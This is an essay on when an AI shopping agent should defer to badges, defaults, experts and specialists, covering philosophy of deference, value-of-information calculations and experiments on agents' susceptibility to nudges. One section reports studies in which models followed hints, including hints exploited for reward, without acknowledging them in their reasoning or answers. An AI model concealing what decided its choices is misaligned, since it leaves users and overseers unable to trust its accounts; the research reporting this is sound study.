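Zagzebski considers a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, and agrees that the patient shouldn't obey. The patient is more certain that taking so many pills would be a mistake than that the physician is a good guide to health, so the advice defeats the patient's belief that the physician is an authority. She argues that this doesn't refute preemption, which applies only while the patient still regards the physician as the better guide.

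Lackey doubts that the preemption view allows this. If the patient has set aside everything else they know about medicine, it is hard to see how 4,000 pills could seem absurd to them. If they use that knowledge to decide whether the physician is still an authority, they are still weighing evidence. She also worries about people who never notice the absurdity. Someone raised in a white supremacist group may sincerely judge that its leaders are the best guides, and the preemption view seems to make that person's beliefs rational.

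The total evidence view handles the prescription easily. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that a patient needs this dose, and a one in a million chance that a doctor would prescribe it by mistake. The prescription is then about a thousand times more likely to be a mistake than to be correct. Hume proposed judging reports of miracles in much the same way, by asking whether it would be stranger for the report to be false or for the event to have happened. He quotes a Roman saying about a statesman famous for his integrity, "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato".

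Thomas Grundmann defends preemption in *Preemptive Authority*, partly by pointing out that some outrageous expert judgements are true. If laypeople rejected every claim that sounded absurd, they would lose some of what experts are best placed to teach them. Hume says that an Indian prince who refused to believe that water freezes "reasoned justly" from his experience of a warm climate, but the prince was wrong. Grundmann thinks laypeople can reject some, but not all, outrageous judgements on grounds that require no knowledge of the subject, such as disagreement from other authorities.

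That advice helps a patient who can get a second opinion, but it helps less when someone has only one expert to consult. Lackey's later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), describes experts who use their standing to hide the harm they do to people who rely on them. These experts may be competent, so testing their competence wouldn't expose them, and a victim who has set her own reasons aside has lost her best means of noticing the harm.

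Weighing a recommendation against other evidence therefore seems a better general policy than simply deferring to it, though the argument from bias is the most serious objection to weighing. If an ink reordering service has predicted a household's needs correctly for two years and then recommends 400 cartridges for next month, an agent that remembers the household prints ten pages a month will suspect a misplaced decimal point.

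Lackey adds that experts should be able to answer questions about their advice, as expert witnesses do for a jury. If a laboratory publishes its measurements, an agent can check whether the test resembled the user's situation. If a badge comes with no explanation, the agent can't check this and can only treat the badge as unexplained evidence or follow it blindly.

### Experts and gurus

Philosophers have also tried to state mathematically what complete deference would be. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses a definition that he adapts from the logician Haim Gaifman's work of 1988. Let *P* be the agent's probabilities and *P′* a set of probabilities that an adviser might have. The agent treats the adviser as an expert if, for every claim *H* on the subject,

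$$P(H \mid \text{the adviser has } P') = P'(H)$$

So an agent that treats a weather forecaster as an expert, and learns that she gives rain a 60% chance, also gives it 60%.

Elga points out that an agent that defers to a forecaster assumes both that she has all the relevant information the agent has and that she draws the right conclusions from it. Either assumption can fail. If the agent knows something important that she doesn't, her forecast may be too high or too low even if her reasoning is perfect. If she is drunk, she may misread excellent data.

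In Elga's example, he has been secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain. The forecaster doesn't know this and gives rain a 5% chance. He shouldn't adopt her 5%, but he shouldn't ignore her either. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the cloud seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom one treats in this way a guru. If *X* is the extra information, the condition becomes

$$P(H \mid \text{the adviser has } P') = P'(H \mid X)$$

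The difference can change which printer an agent buys. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is an 80% chance that any given buyer prints every week. For weekly users it gives printer A an 85% chance of being the better choice, and for people who leave their printer idle for weeks it gives A only 10%, because A's ink dries out. For a buyer it knows nothing about, the laboratory therefore gives A a probability of

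$$0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.70$$

Suppose an agent knows that its user often leaves the printer idle for weeks. If it treats the laboratory as an expert, it adopts the 70% and buys A. If it treats the laboratory as a guru, it gives A 10% and buys B. In both cases it relies entirely on the laboratory's judgement about printers.

The agent may have guessed the user's habits from only a few old messages. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that the printer will often sit idle, the probability for A is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.85, or about 33%. B is still the better choice if the agent is more than about 47% sure that the printer will often sit idle.

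Elga thinks that real experts and gurus are rare, because complete deference means accepting an adviser's opinion whatever it turns out to be. He would believe his forecaster if she were confident of snow, but he would conclude that she was crazy if she were confident that it would rain eggplants. Nobody can be certain of having picked a good adviser, either. Most advisers therefore deserve partial deference. How much to give a particular dentist or gossipy neighbour is, in his view, a huge question, and the answer differs from field to field.

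### Letting the source decide

Gaifman's condition also fails for experts who have doubts about their own opinions. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call these experts "modest". An expert in their sense can be a person or simply the opinion that the available evidence really supports, which may be hard to work out.

Suppose the test reports on two printers, A and B, are hard to interpret. If A is better, the reports support 90% confidence in A, but if B is better, they support only 20% confidence in A. An agent that learned that 90% was the correct reading could infer that A was better, so it should be certain of A rather than copy the 90%.

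A popular repair, called New Reflection, is to adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning which opinion was the expert one. This resembles treating the expert as a guru, but Dorst and colleagues show that it also permits deferring to a misleading expert. In a reversed version of the example, the reports support 20% confidence in A when A is better and 80% when B is better. An agent who thinks A and B are equally likely to be better can satisfy New Reflection here, even though anyone who bought the printer the reports favoured would always get the worse one.

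Dorst and colleagues suggest defining deference through decisions instead. An agent defers to an expert if, for any choice it might face, it would rather have the choice made using the expert's opinions than its own. They compare this to granting someone a power of attorney. In the original example, an agent with even odds should hand over the decision, because the reports always favour the better printer, but it should refuse in the reversed one.

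They then prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition on the agent's beliefs, which they call Total Trust. For any quantity *X* and any number *t*,

$$E(X \mid \text{the expert's estimate of } X \text{ is at least } t) \geq t$$

Here *E* is the agent's estimate, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. If the agent learns only that the expert expects a printer's ink to cost at least $3 a month, its own estimate should also be at least $3. If it learns only that the expert expects the ink to cost at most $3 a month, its estimate must likewise be at most $3.

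An agent that violates the condition wouldn't want to delegate. Suppose it thinks that whenever the expert values a gift voucher at $10 or more, the voucher is worth only $8 on average. The agent is offered either the voucher or $9.99, and the expert's other possible valuations are all well below $10. The expert would take the voucher exactly when the agent expects it to be worth $8, so the agent would do better to take the money itself.

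Trusting someone to decide doesn't require copying their probabilities. *Local Trust*, a post based on the same research, illustrates this with a forecaster called Alice. The listener believes the following about her:

| Alice's probability of rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

The listener's probability of rain is 40%. When Alice says 75%, the listener should believe 70%, so Alice isn't an expert in Gaifman's sense. But on any bet about rain, the listener expects to do at least as well by letting Alice decide as by deciding without her forecast.

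Suppose a bet wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't. The listener, who puts the chance of rain at 40%, would decline and make nothing. Alice would accept whenever her probability was 75% or 100%, and would earn $1.20 on average. The listener would do better than either by hearing Alice's forecast before deciding. When Alice says 75%, the listener would put the chance at 70%, which is too low to take the bet. The listener would therefore accept only when Alice was certain, and would earn about $1.87 on average. Knowing about Alice's overconfidence is useful to the listener even though she is the better forecaster.

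Dorst and colleagues prove a similar link between trust and accuracy. An agent totally trusts an expert about a quantity exactly when it expects the expert's estimate to be more accurate than its own on every reasonable measure, provided that "reasonable" includes a wide range of measures. The result applies to one quantity at a time, so it holds even if the agent trusts the expert about nothing else.

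In this theory, the expert supplies only the probabilities, and the person who delegates still decides what counts as a good outcome. An ink maker's engineers may estimate running costs far better than any agent could, and the agent should use their estimates if it has them. Buying whatever the maker recommends is different, because the maker chose that product partly to serve its own aims.

### What the source doesn't know about the user

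A shop shows the same badge to every visitor, while the agent may know that its user prints ten pages a month, has a small desk and hates subscriptions. To treat the shop as a guru, the agent would have to work out which printer the shop would have picked if it had known all this, and a badge gives almost no basis for that. A review that recommends one printer for heavy use and another for occasional use gives a much better basis, because its author has said how the advice depends on the buyer.

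An agent should therefore weigh most cues on a shopping page. If it knows only that the printers cost the same and that printer A has a badge, it should buy A, even though the badge is weak evidence. The agent is still weighing the badge rather than deferring to it, because it would stop favouring A once it had read the specifications and found that A was unlikely to suit the user.

The user is usually the best source on some questions, such as whether a noisy printer would annoy them or an extra $20 matters to them. If a user says they dislike subscriptions, an agent has little reason to weigh that against a shop's view that customers love them.

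### A default set by specialists

Some defaults deserve almost full deference. Suppose the user's new printer won't connect to their computer, and the agent finds a forum post that recommends turning off the computer's firewall, the software that blocks unwanted connections. The home network is small, the printer is the only new device on it, and the agent can't think of anyone who would attack it. The agent should still be very reluctant to turn the firewall off, because security specialists decided that it should be on by default.

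These specialists, like the software makers who turn on automatic security updates, know the risks well and gain little from a bad setting. Knowing the user's habits, such as how many pages they print, helps the agent little here because an automated attack doesn't depend on them. If the agent can't think of an attacker, that is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

Suppose the specialists are right about such settings 99% of the time, the agent is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the specialists are right 96% of the time. An agent that weighs the evidence well will keep the firewall on, which is also what the preemption view recommends. The argument from bias now supports a firm rule, because an agent under pressure to get the printer working may overrate its own reasons for an exception. The agent should leave the firewall on and look for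 another solution, such as following the maker's instructions for letting this one printer through.

The agent should still set the rule aside if it has the kind of evidence the patient had about the 4,000 pills. For example, the firewall's developers may have announced that a faulty update is blocking every printer, in which case the specialists themselves have changed their advice.

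## Deciding whether to accept, check, ask or disclose

The earlier calculation gave a 48% chance that printer A is better for the user and a 52% chance that printer B is. The agent could buy B immediately, look for more evidence, or ask the user. The right choice depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as on the probabilities.

### What a check is worth

Decision theorists call the benefit of learning something before a choice the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it to decide when an AI agent should ask its user a question. For each possible answer, the agent estimates how good its best choice would then be. It averages these estimates and subtracts how good its current choice would be. Answers that leave the choice unchanged contribute nothing, so

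$$\text{net value} = P(\text{choice changes}) \times \text{average gain when it changes} - \text{cost of checking}$$

Suppose the printers cost the same and the better one is worth $30 more to the user over its lifetime. The amounts in this section are illustrative. The agent could consult a second, independent laboratory that picks the better of two printers 80% of the time. This laboratory has a 49% chance of favouring A, which would raise the probability that A is better to 79% and change the agent's choice. Switching to A would then be worth about $17 on average, so the check is worth about $8.40 before subtracting its cost. The agent should read the results if they are free, but buy B without checking if they require a $10 subscription.

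The agent would gain nothing by checking the sales figures, because it would buy B whatever they showed. Proof that A outsells B would raise the odds on A only from 0.90 to 0.92, still favouring B, and proof of the opposite would lower them. The second laboratory would be just as useless to an agent that was already 90% sure of B, because a result in favour of A would still leave it 69% sure of B.

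A common alternative, asking questions until the agent's confidence passes a fixed threshold, ignores the stakes. In one of the tests by Dong, Hu and colleagues, a correct guess at an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, so a question about the illness could be worth ten times as much. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, which also covered flights and online shopping. But it relies on the model's own estimates of what it knows, so an overconfident agent will check too little.

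### An error that repeats every month

On the earlier figures, the ink subscription costs $2 a month, and cartridges cost $1 a month, or $2.50 if the ink dries out. The subscription has about an 8% chance of saving this user money. Suppose it saves money only if the ink dries out.

If the agent leaves the box ticked, the expected loss is only 88 cents in the first month but about $31.50 over three years, which is more than the difference between a good choice of printer and a bad one.

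The value of checking grows in the same way. An agent that plans to untick the box could first search the reviews to find out how long the ink lasts. If the reviews gave a clear answer, there would be an 8% chance of changing the plan and saving $18 over three years, so the search is worth about $1.50. That justifies reading some reviews but probably not interrupting the user. For an agent that would otherwise leave the box ticked, the same search is worth about $33, though the agent could get most of that benefit by unticking the box without searching.

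An agent should consider how long a mistake would last. If the user would notice the charge and cancel after three months, a bad subscription costs $3 instead of $36. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes such corrections into account. When simulated users could easily correct its answers, it often calculated that asking first would add nothing. In a separate test on household tasks, it learned and satisfied 56–59% of people's preferences, compared with 44% for an agent trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. But those simulated users responded to every answer. A real person may not look at a $2 line on a card statement for years, so a subscription that is easy to cancel may still be expensive.

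### How sure the agent should be

Suppose that following a cue gains the user *G* if the cue is right and loses *L* if it is wrong. Without further checks, the agent should follow it only if the probability *p* that it is right satisfies

$$p > \frac{L}{L + G}$$

| Action | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy A instead of B at the same price | $30 | $30 | 50% |
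| Buy A when it costs $20 more | $10 | $50 | 83% |
| Keep the subscription for three years | $18 | $36 | 67% |
| Keep it, but cancel after three months if it is a bad deal | $18 | $3 | 14% |
| Install an update that permanently blocks other brands' cartridges | $10 | $190 | 95% |

Adding $20 to the price greatly raises the threshold for accepting, because it reduces the gain and increases the loss. Being able to undo a mistake lowers the threshold, but the ticked box, at 8%, still falls below it even when cancelling is easy.

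If the possible gain and loss both become ten times larger, the confidence required to act stays the same, but a check is worth ten times as much. An agent choosing a printer for one family can therefore reasonably act on a 52% chance, while one choosing 500 printers for a school district should look harder before acting on it.

An agent should account for a seller's profit mainly in the likelihood ratio it assigns to the seller's advice. If it has already discounted the advice and then also demands extra confidence, it may be counting the same fault twice. Some extra caution may still be justified, because the agent's estimate of the bias is uncertain and the errors all cost the user money. A shop can also try out many wordings and keep the ones that agents follow. So when the seller gains from acceptance and the amount is large, the agent should seek some support from a source that doesn't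 share the profit.

### Questions that only the user can answer

A good question for an agent to ask is one the user can easily answer and whose answer could change the choice. If the agent is choosing a printer, it can ask how much the user minds noise, or whether they would pay $20 to avoid it, because evidence about printers can't settle either. Asking "Would you prefer A or B?" is less useful because the answer may depend on which printer jams less, which the user can't be expected to know and the agent is better placed to find out.

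In the earlier example, a laboratory recommended printer A for people who print weekly and printer B for people whose printer sits idle. The agent thought there was a 70% chance that the user's printer would sit idle. If it asks, there is a 30% chance that the user will say they print every week. The agent would then switch to A and gain about $21 on average, given the same $30 difference in value. Asking is therefore worth about $6.30, which is surely more than a few seconds of the user's time are worth.

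An agent can sometimes learn what a person prefers from their past behaviour instead of asking. In the flight test by Dong, Hu and colleagues, agents saw which flights a person had chosen in five earlier rounds and asked only about preferences that remained unclear. A flight's popularity with other passengers would have been a poor substitute for those choices.

### Extras that nobody asked for

If an agent is setting up the new printer for a user in Germany and the installer recommends A4 paper, the agent should accept, since the task requires some paper size and this one is very likely right. The pre-ticked ink subscription is different because the agent can complete the purchase without it. Leaving the box ticked also commits the user to a payment they never requested, even though the agent hasn't clicked anything.

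The agent would need permission for the subscription even if it were 95% sure that the subscription would save money, so the threshold formula is the wrong test here. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 says that the user and the assistant should share an understanding of which goals the assistant may pursue, how much it may spend and when it must stop to ask. The assistant has to stay within that scope even when going beyond it seems to benefit the user. It can tell the user about a good offer and wait for an answer.

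Some extras are harder to classify. If printer B needs a $6 cable that isn't included, and the user asked for a printer they can use tonight, the cable is part of the task, but a $25 extended warranty isn't, even if the shop recommends it. An agent can test an extra by imagining that its checkbox started empty and asking whether the user's request would be a reason to tick it.

### When to ask for confirmation

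OpenAI counts spending money, sending emails, deleting files and expanding access to data as side effects. It wants the assistant to minimize these, particularly the irreversible ones, and to prefer steps it can undo itself over steps the user would have to undo. For instance, if a user asks for help clearing out old promotional emails, the assistant offers to archive them instead of deleting them. Before an irreversible step, it might make a backup or do a trial run.

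By this standard, an agent can put a printer in the basket without asking, because it can remove the printer later. It should ask before accepting anything that renews automatically, and before paying unless the user has authorised the purchase. It should also ask before taking a non-refundable "today only" deal, unless the user has agreed to give up the right to return the printer.

OpenAI warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically. In its example of a business trip to London, the assistant lists its assumptions and a $4,000 budget, asks for confirmation once, and then makes all the bookings. An agent buying a printer could likewise ask at the start how much it can spend and whether subscriptions are acceptable. Someone who is happy for it to spend freely can set a high limit.

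### Finding out what a cue did

An agent that has chosen a printer that has a badge can choose again with the badge removed, preferably in a fresh session that doesn't contain its first answer. If it reliably switches to a different printer, the badge determined its original choice.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) ran a version of this test on shopping models in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed the models two headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of them. The two products carried the sentence equally often and appeared first equally often.

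The order of products matters because GPT-4o, the main test model, chose the first product listed in 56% of trials, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in about 97%. If the order is shuffled, a model that always takes the first option chooses each product half the time, so it appears to have no preference. An agent should therefore check whether it still chooses the same product when the order changes. Even if it does, the choice may rest on a misleading badge, and shuffling also discards any real information in the shop's ranking.

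Deleting a badge can also mislead. GPT-4o nearly always favoured a product with an extra sentence over an otherwise equal one, even when the sentence was neutral. Replacing the badge with a neutral sentence of similar length gives a fairer comparison.

If the choice stays the same without the badge, the badge may still have influenced it. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product close to 100% of the time whether the sentence added to it was a strong best-seller claim or a neutral one. Buecheler and colleagues then raised that product's price. The model abandoned it at a premium of about 2% with the neutral sentence, but only at about 13% with the best-seller claim. Another cue can also hide a badge's influence, as when printer A loses its badge but still has 2,000 reviews that show it is popular.

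A switch doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake. When two printers are otherwise equal, even a weak badge is a good reason to choose one over the other. Buecheler and colleagues state that they measure influence, which may be rational. Judging whether the agent gave the badge too much weight requires a separate estimate of how much it deserved. Models' answers also vary randomly, so the researchers repeated each comparison 24 times at each price. An agent that runs a comparison only once may mistake chance for influence.

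An agent can also look for a source with different interests. If a printer maker warns that other brands' cartridges leak, a company that refills cartridges has a strong reason to deny it, while a school that runs 40 of these printers has little reason to take either side. An admission by the refill company that its cartridges leak would be much stronger evidence than a denial, as with a seller's advice against its own profit. Different interests don't guarantee independence, though, since the school may only be repeating what the maker told it.

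### Telling the user what decided the choice

The agent should tell the user about any cue whose removal would have changed its choice, and about any default it accepted that costs money. It needn't list every cue it saw, since the one that mattered would be hard to find in a list of 20. For example, it might report, "The two printers looked about equally good, and I chose A because the shop calls it its most popular." The user can then reply that they don't care which printer sells best. If the agent praises A's print speed instead, the user will misunderstand why it chose A, even though the praise may be true.

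This is difficult in practice because models often leave such influences out of their explanations. The best-known evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and GPQA. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded outcomes helped only modestly. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

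Young then ran a similar experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said a Stanford professor believed the answer was, say, C. Another said the model had chosen C in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and a judge model decided whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint each time.

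Models acknowledged the hint in 70% of cases overall, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 54% for the professor's opinion, the hint most like an expert endorsement on a shopping page, and 36% for the supposed earlier answer. Larger models weren't consistently more open. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, far above the 39% in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement. A different scoring method raised the overall figure to 83%, so these percentages depend partly on how acknowledgement is scored.

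The figures also cover reasoning that users may never see. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. When a model followed a hint, these words appeared only in the reasoning in 55% of cases and in neither place in another 12%. GPT-OSS-120B followed hints 819 times, and none of those answers contained any of the words. Keyword searches miss paraphrases, but a user who read just the answers would probably have learned about the hint in only about a third of cases.

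Newer models still follow hints without mentioning them. In a 2026 replication posted on the forum LessWrong, Dhoot tested 11 models from six families on questions they could usually answer correctly. With simple hints, all 11 did this more often than chance would explain, by margins ranging from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. The models rarely followed hints that took arithmetic to decode, and when they did, they worked through the decoding openly. A "most popular" badge needs no decoding, so it resembles the hints that models tend to follow without mentioning.

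An agent may be even less likely to mention a helpful badge than a misleading one. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Omissions also occur in decisions that look more like an agent's work. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave seven models pairs of job, loan or university applications that differed in one attribute. When a pair received different decisions, they checked whether the model had cited that attribute. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. It took 2,500 applications to establish an effect that small, which is impractical for an agent in the middle of a purchase,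 but developers could run the same test with badges.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) objects that a model's written reasoning isn't necessarily false just because it doesn't mention a hint. A hint can affect the answer through that reasoning without being named, and models allowed to write more mentioned hints up to 90% of the time in some settings. This matters for researchers who use the reasoning to monitor a model, but it helps a shopper less, because an agent that leaves out the badge still hasn't told the shopper that the badge decided the purchase.

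Asking the model why it chose A is therefore not enough. A shopping service could run the choice several times with and without the badge, and add a note to the order if the badge changes the usual choice. For a $150 printer, the extra runs would cost very little. For a weekly grocery order of 80 items, the service might run the comparison only for the few items where the recommended brand costs noticeably more.

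## How agents respond to badges, defaults and ratings

In experiments with simulated shops, AI agents usually follow badges, defaults and ratings, often more readily than people do. It is harder to tell whether agents rely on these cues too much, because an agent that gives a weak cue exactly the right weight can make the same choices as one that accepts every label as accurate.

### Preselected groceries

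In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) built an online supermarket modelled on one from an earlier experiment with people. They told each agent that its user was planning a meal for friends and asked it to pick its preferred product in each of six categories, such as milk, pasta and coffee beans. Each category had two products, shown side by side with a picture and a short description.

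A third of the 3,600 agents saw the plain shop. Another third found one product in each category already selected. The rest saw one product in each category labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. Both cues are nudges, which are changes in presentation that shift choices without removing options or materially changing their prices. Within each group, the shop steered half the agents towards one set of products and half towards the other, so any general preference for one product cancels out. Agents that ignored the cues would choose the product they were steered towards half the time on average.

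The agents ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each of those companies. Half had reasoning switched off, and half used a high reasoning setting, which makes a model work through a problem at length before acting. Together they made 21,600 choices.

| What the shop showed | Target chosen, no reasoning | Target chosen, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | about 50% | about 50% |
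| Target already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Target labelled "highest customer satisfaction" | 96% | 98% |

About half of these choices would have gone to the target without the cues. Assuming the cues never turned an agent away from the target, preselection changed 84% of the other choices without reasoning and 72% with it. The satisfaction label changed 92% without reasoning and 96% with it.

Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time with reasoning off but only 48% with it on, when the default had almost no effect. GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction label 91% of the time with reasoning off and 99% with it on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the labelled product every time at both settings. Defaults had more effect on the smaller models and the label had more effect on the larger ones, although Halimeh and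 colleagues treat this pattern as tentative because they hadn't predicted it.

The agents responded to both cues more strongly than the people in the original experiment did. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which kinds of influence affect an agent but doesn't make the agent more robust. They compare this to the distinction psychologists draw between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.

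The figures also fit a more charitable explanation. A ticked box beside a carton of milk gives an agent very little information about the milk, while a label reporting customers' satisfaction gives it at least some. An agent that thinks harder should therefore give less weight to the box and more to the label.

### Why following a label 98% of the time can be right

The satisfaction label carried no information about which product was better, since the researchers put it on both equally often. But the agents could not know that, and if two cartons of milk otherwise look equally good, even a weak cue is enough reason to choose the labelled one every time.

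An agent's selection rate is a poor measure of how confident it is that a labelled product is better. An agent that is 51% sure the labelled milk is better and one that is 99% sure will both choose it.

This defence works only if the agent saw little other difference between the products, and the 50% figure for the plain shop doesn't establish that. Suppose the agents picked organic milk over ordinary milk 90% of the time when there was no cue. Because each milk is the target for half the agents, the target would still be chosen 50% of the time on average. To reach 98% with a label, nearly all the agents steered towards ordinary milk would have to give up a fairly firm preference. Whether that was a mistake would depend on how good their reasons for preferring organic milk were.

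An experimenter can test whether an agent relies too much on a cue by adding a drawback to following it, presenting stronger evidence against it, or changing how informative it is and seeing whether the agent responds. Researchers have tried versions of all three.

### How much extra an agent will pay for a badge

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock marketplace that shows eight Amazon listings at a time, in two rows of four. They asked agents to buy products suited to a typical person, covering eight kinds of product from toothpaste to washing machines. In 500 scenarios for each kind, they shuffled the positions and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also randomly added "Sponsored" tags, "Overall Pick" endorsements and low-stock warnings, so tagged products were no better on average than untagged ones.

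They then fitted a standard model of choice, which gives each product *j* a score *U* and assumes that the agent chooses it with probability

$$P(\text{choose } j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

The score adds up the effects of position, tags, price, rating, number of reviews and the product itself. Because price and tags both count toward the same score, the researchers could calculate how large a price increase would cancel the benefit of a badge. The table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

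| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen with "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Chosen with "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Chosen with 0.1 more stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price increase that cancels "Overall Pick" | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Price increase that cancels 0.1 more stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |

All three models sensibly favored products that were cheaper, better rated, more widely reviewed or endorsed by the marketplace, and were slightly less likely to choose sponsored ones. Low-stock warnings had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 but made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to choose a product.

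The sizes are harder to defend. If *p* is the probability that the badged product is the better one, and *V* is how much more the better one is worth to the user, the badge justifies paying extra up to

$$(2p - 1) \times V$$

In the printer example, the better printer was worth $30 more over its lifetime, and a badge with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raised *p* to 60%. That badge justifies paying $6 extra, or 4% of the price of a $150 printer, and even proof that the badged printer was better would justify only $30. An agent that weighed badges against price as Claude Sonnet 4 does would pay up to $138 extra.

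The comparison depends on the assumed $30, and a good toothpaste may well be worth twice the price of a bad one. Allouah and colleagues also kept their price changes small enough to leave the market recognisable, so their formula is probably less reliable for premiums of 92% or 138%. For comparison, GPT-4o in the test by Buecheler and colleagues stopped choosing a product with a best-seller claim once it cost about 13% more. On a $150 printer, that limit would be reasonable if the claim had a likelihood ratio of about 4.7.

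Whatever the better product is worth, the three models can't all be right about how informative the "Overall Pick" badge is. GPT-4.1 treated it as worth about 0.1 stars, Claude Sonnet 4 as worth 0.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as worth 0.35, even though they saw the same kinds of badges on the same kinds of pages and were buying for the same imaginary shopper.

### Cues that agents miss

Allouah and colleagues also ran tests with a single right answer, in which all the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. When one product was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it in more than 63% of trials and GPT-4o in 25%. The newer GPT-4.1 still missed a slightly lower price in about 9% of trials.

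Models also made mistakes with ratings. When one product had 0.1 more stars, GPT-4o chose a different one in 71.7% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7% and GPT-4.1 in about 15%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash never did. So the same model can overvalue a badge and overlook a small advantage that has no downside. Larger differences in price or rating reduced the errors.

Position may explain some of these failures. All three models in the main experiment favoured the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price, compared with a 17% increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A preference for the top row could be reasonable, since many shops rank better products higher. But GPT-4.1 also favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. Column position is unlikely to convey anything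 about quality that would justify all three preferences.

The position effects remained when the agents received a plain ranked list of product data instead of a page, so layout alone doesn't explain them. A model update can also change them. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top one.

*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with field data on people. The agents looked at more listings than people do, and a low rank did less to deter them from inspecting a product. Unlike people, they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle.

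Some of these findings seem to hold for newer models. A later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, also called *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It again reports that sponsored tags make agents less likely to choose a product, platform promotion makes them more likely to choose it, and the effect of a product's position differs between models. Research described in Harvard Business Review (2026) tested eight common promotional tactics on four models. Only product ratings consistently affected the agents much as they affect people. Scarcity warnings and crossed-out prices had inconsistent or negative effects.

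Sellers can win more purchases by tailoring a product's description to a particular model. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most rewrites made no detectable difference, but one raised a phone case's share by 23.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The new wording may have made a useful feature easier to spot, so the agent wasn't necessarily misled.

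### What happens when other evidence is available

A badge should matter most when nothing else distinguishes two products. Cherep, Ma and colleagues tested this in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), with 17 models and more than 80,000 trials. Each agent had two product pages open and had to buy one of the products. In most trials the researchers added a sentence below one product's title, such as one saying it was a best seller.

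They did this with three sets of product pairs. In the original set, ratings could differ by up to ten points out of 100 and prices by up to 50%. In the second set, the two products had the same rating, and in the third, they had the same rating and price. The table shows how much the added sentence raised a product's chance of being chosen, in percentage points, averaged over ten different sentences.

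| Model | Ratings and prices can differ | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.0 | 41.8 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

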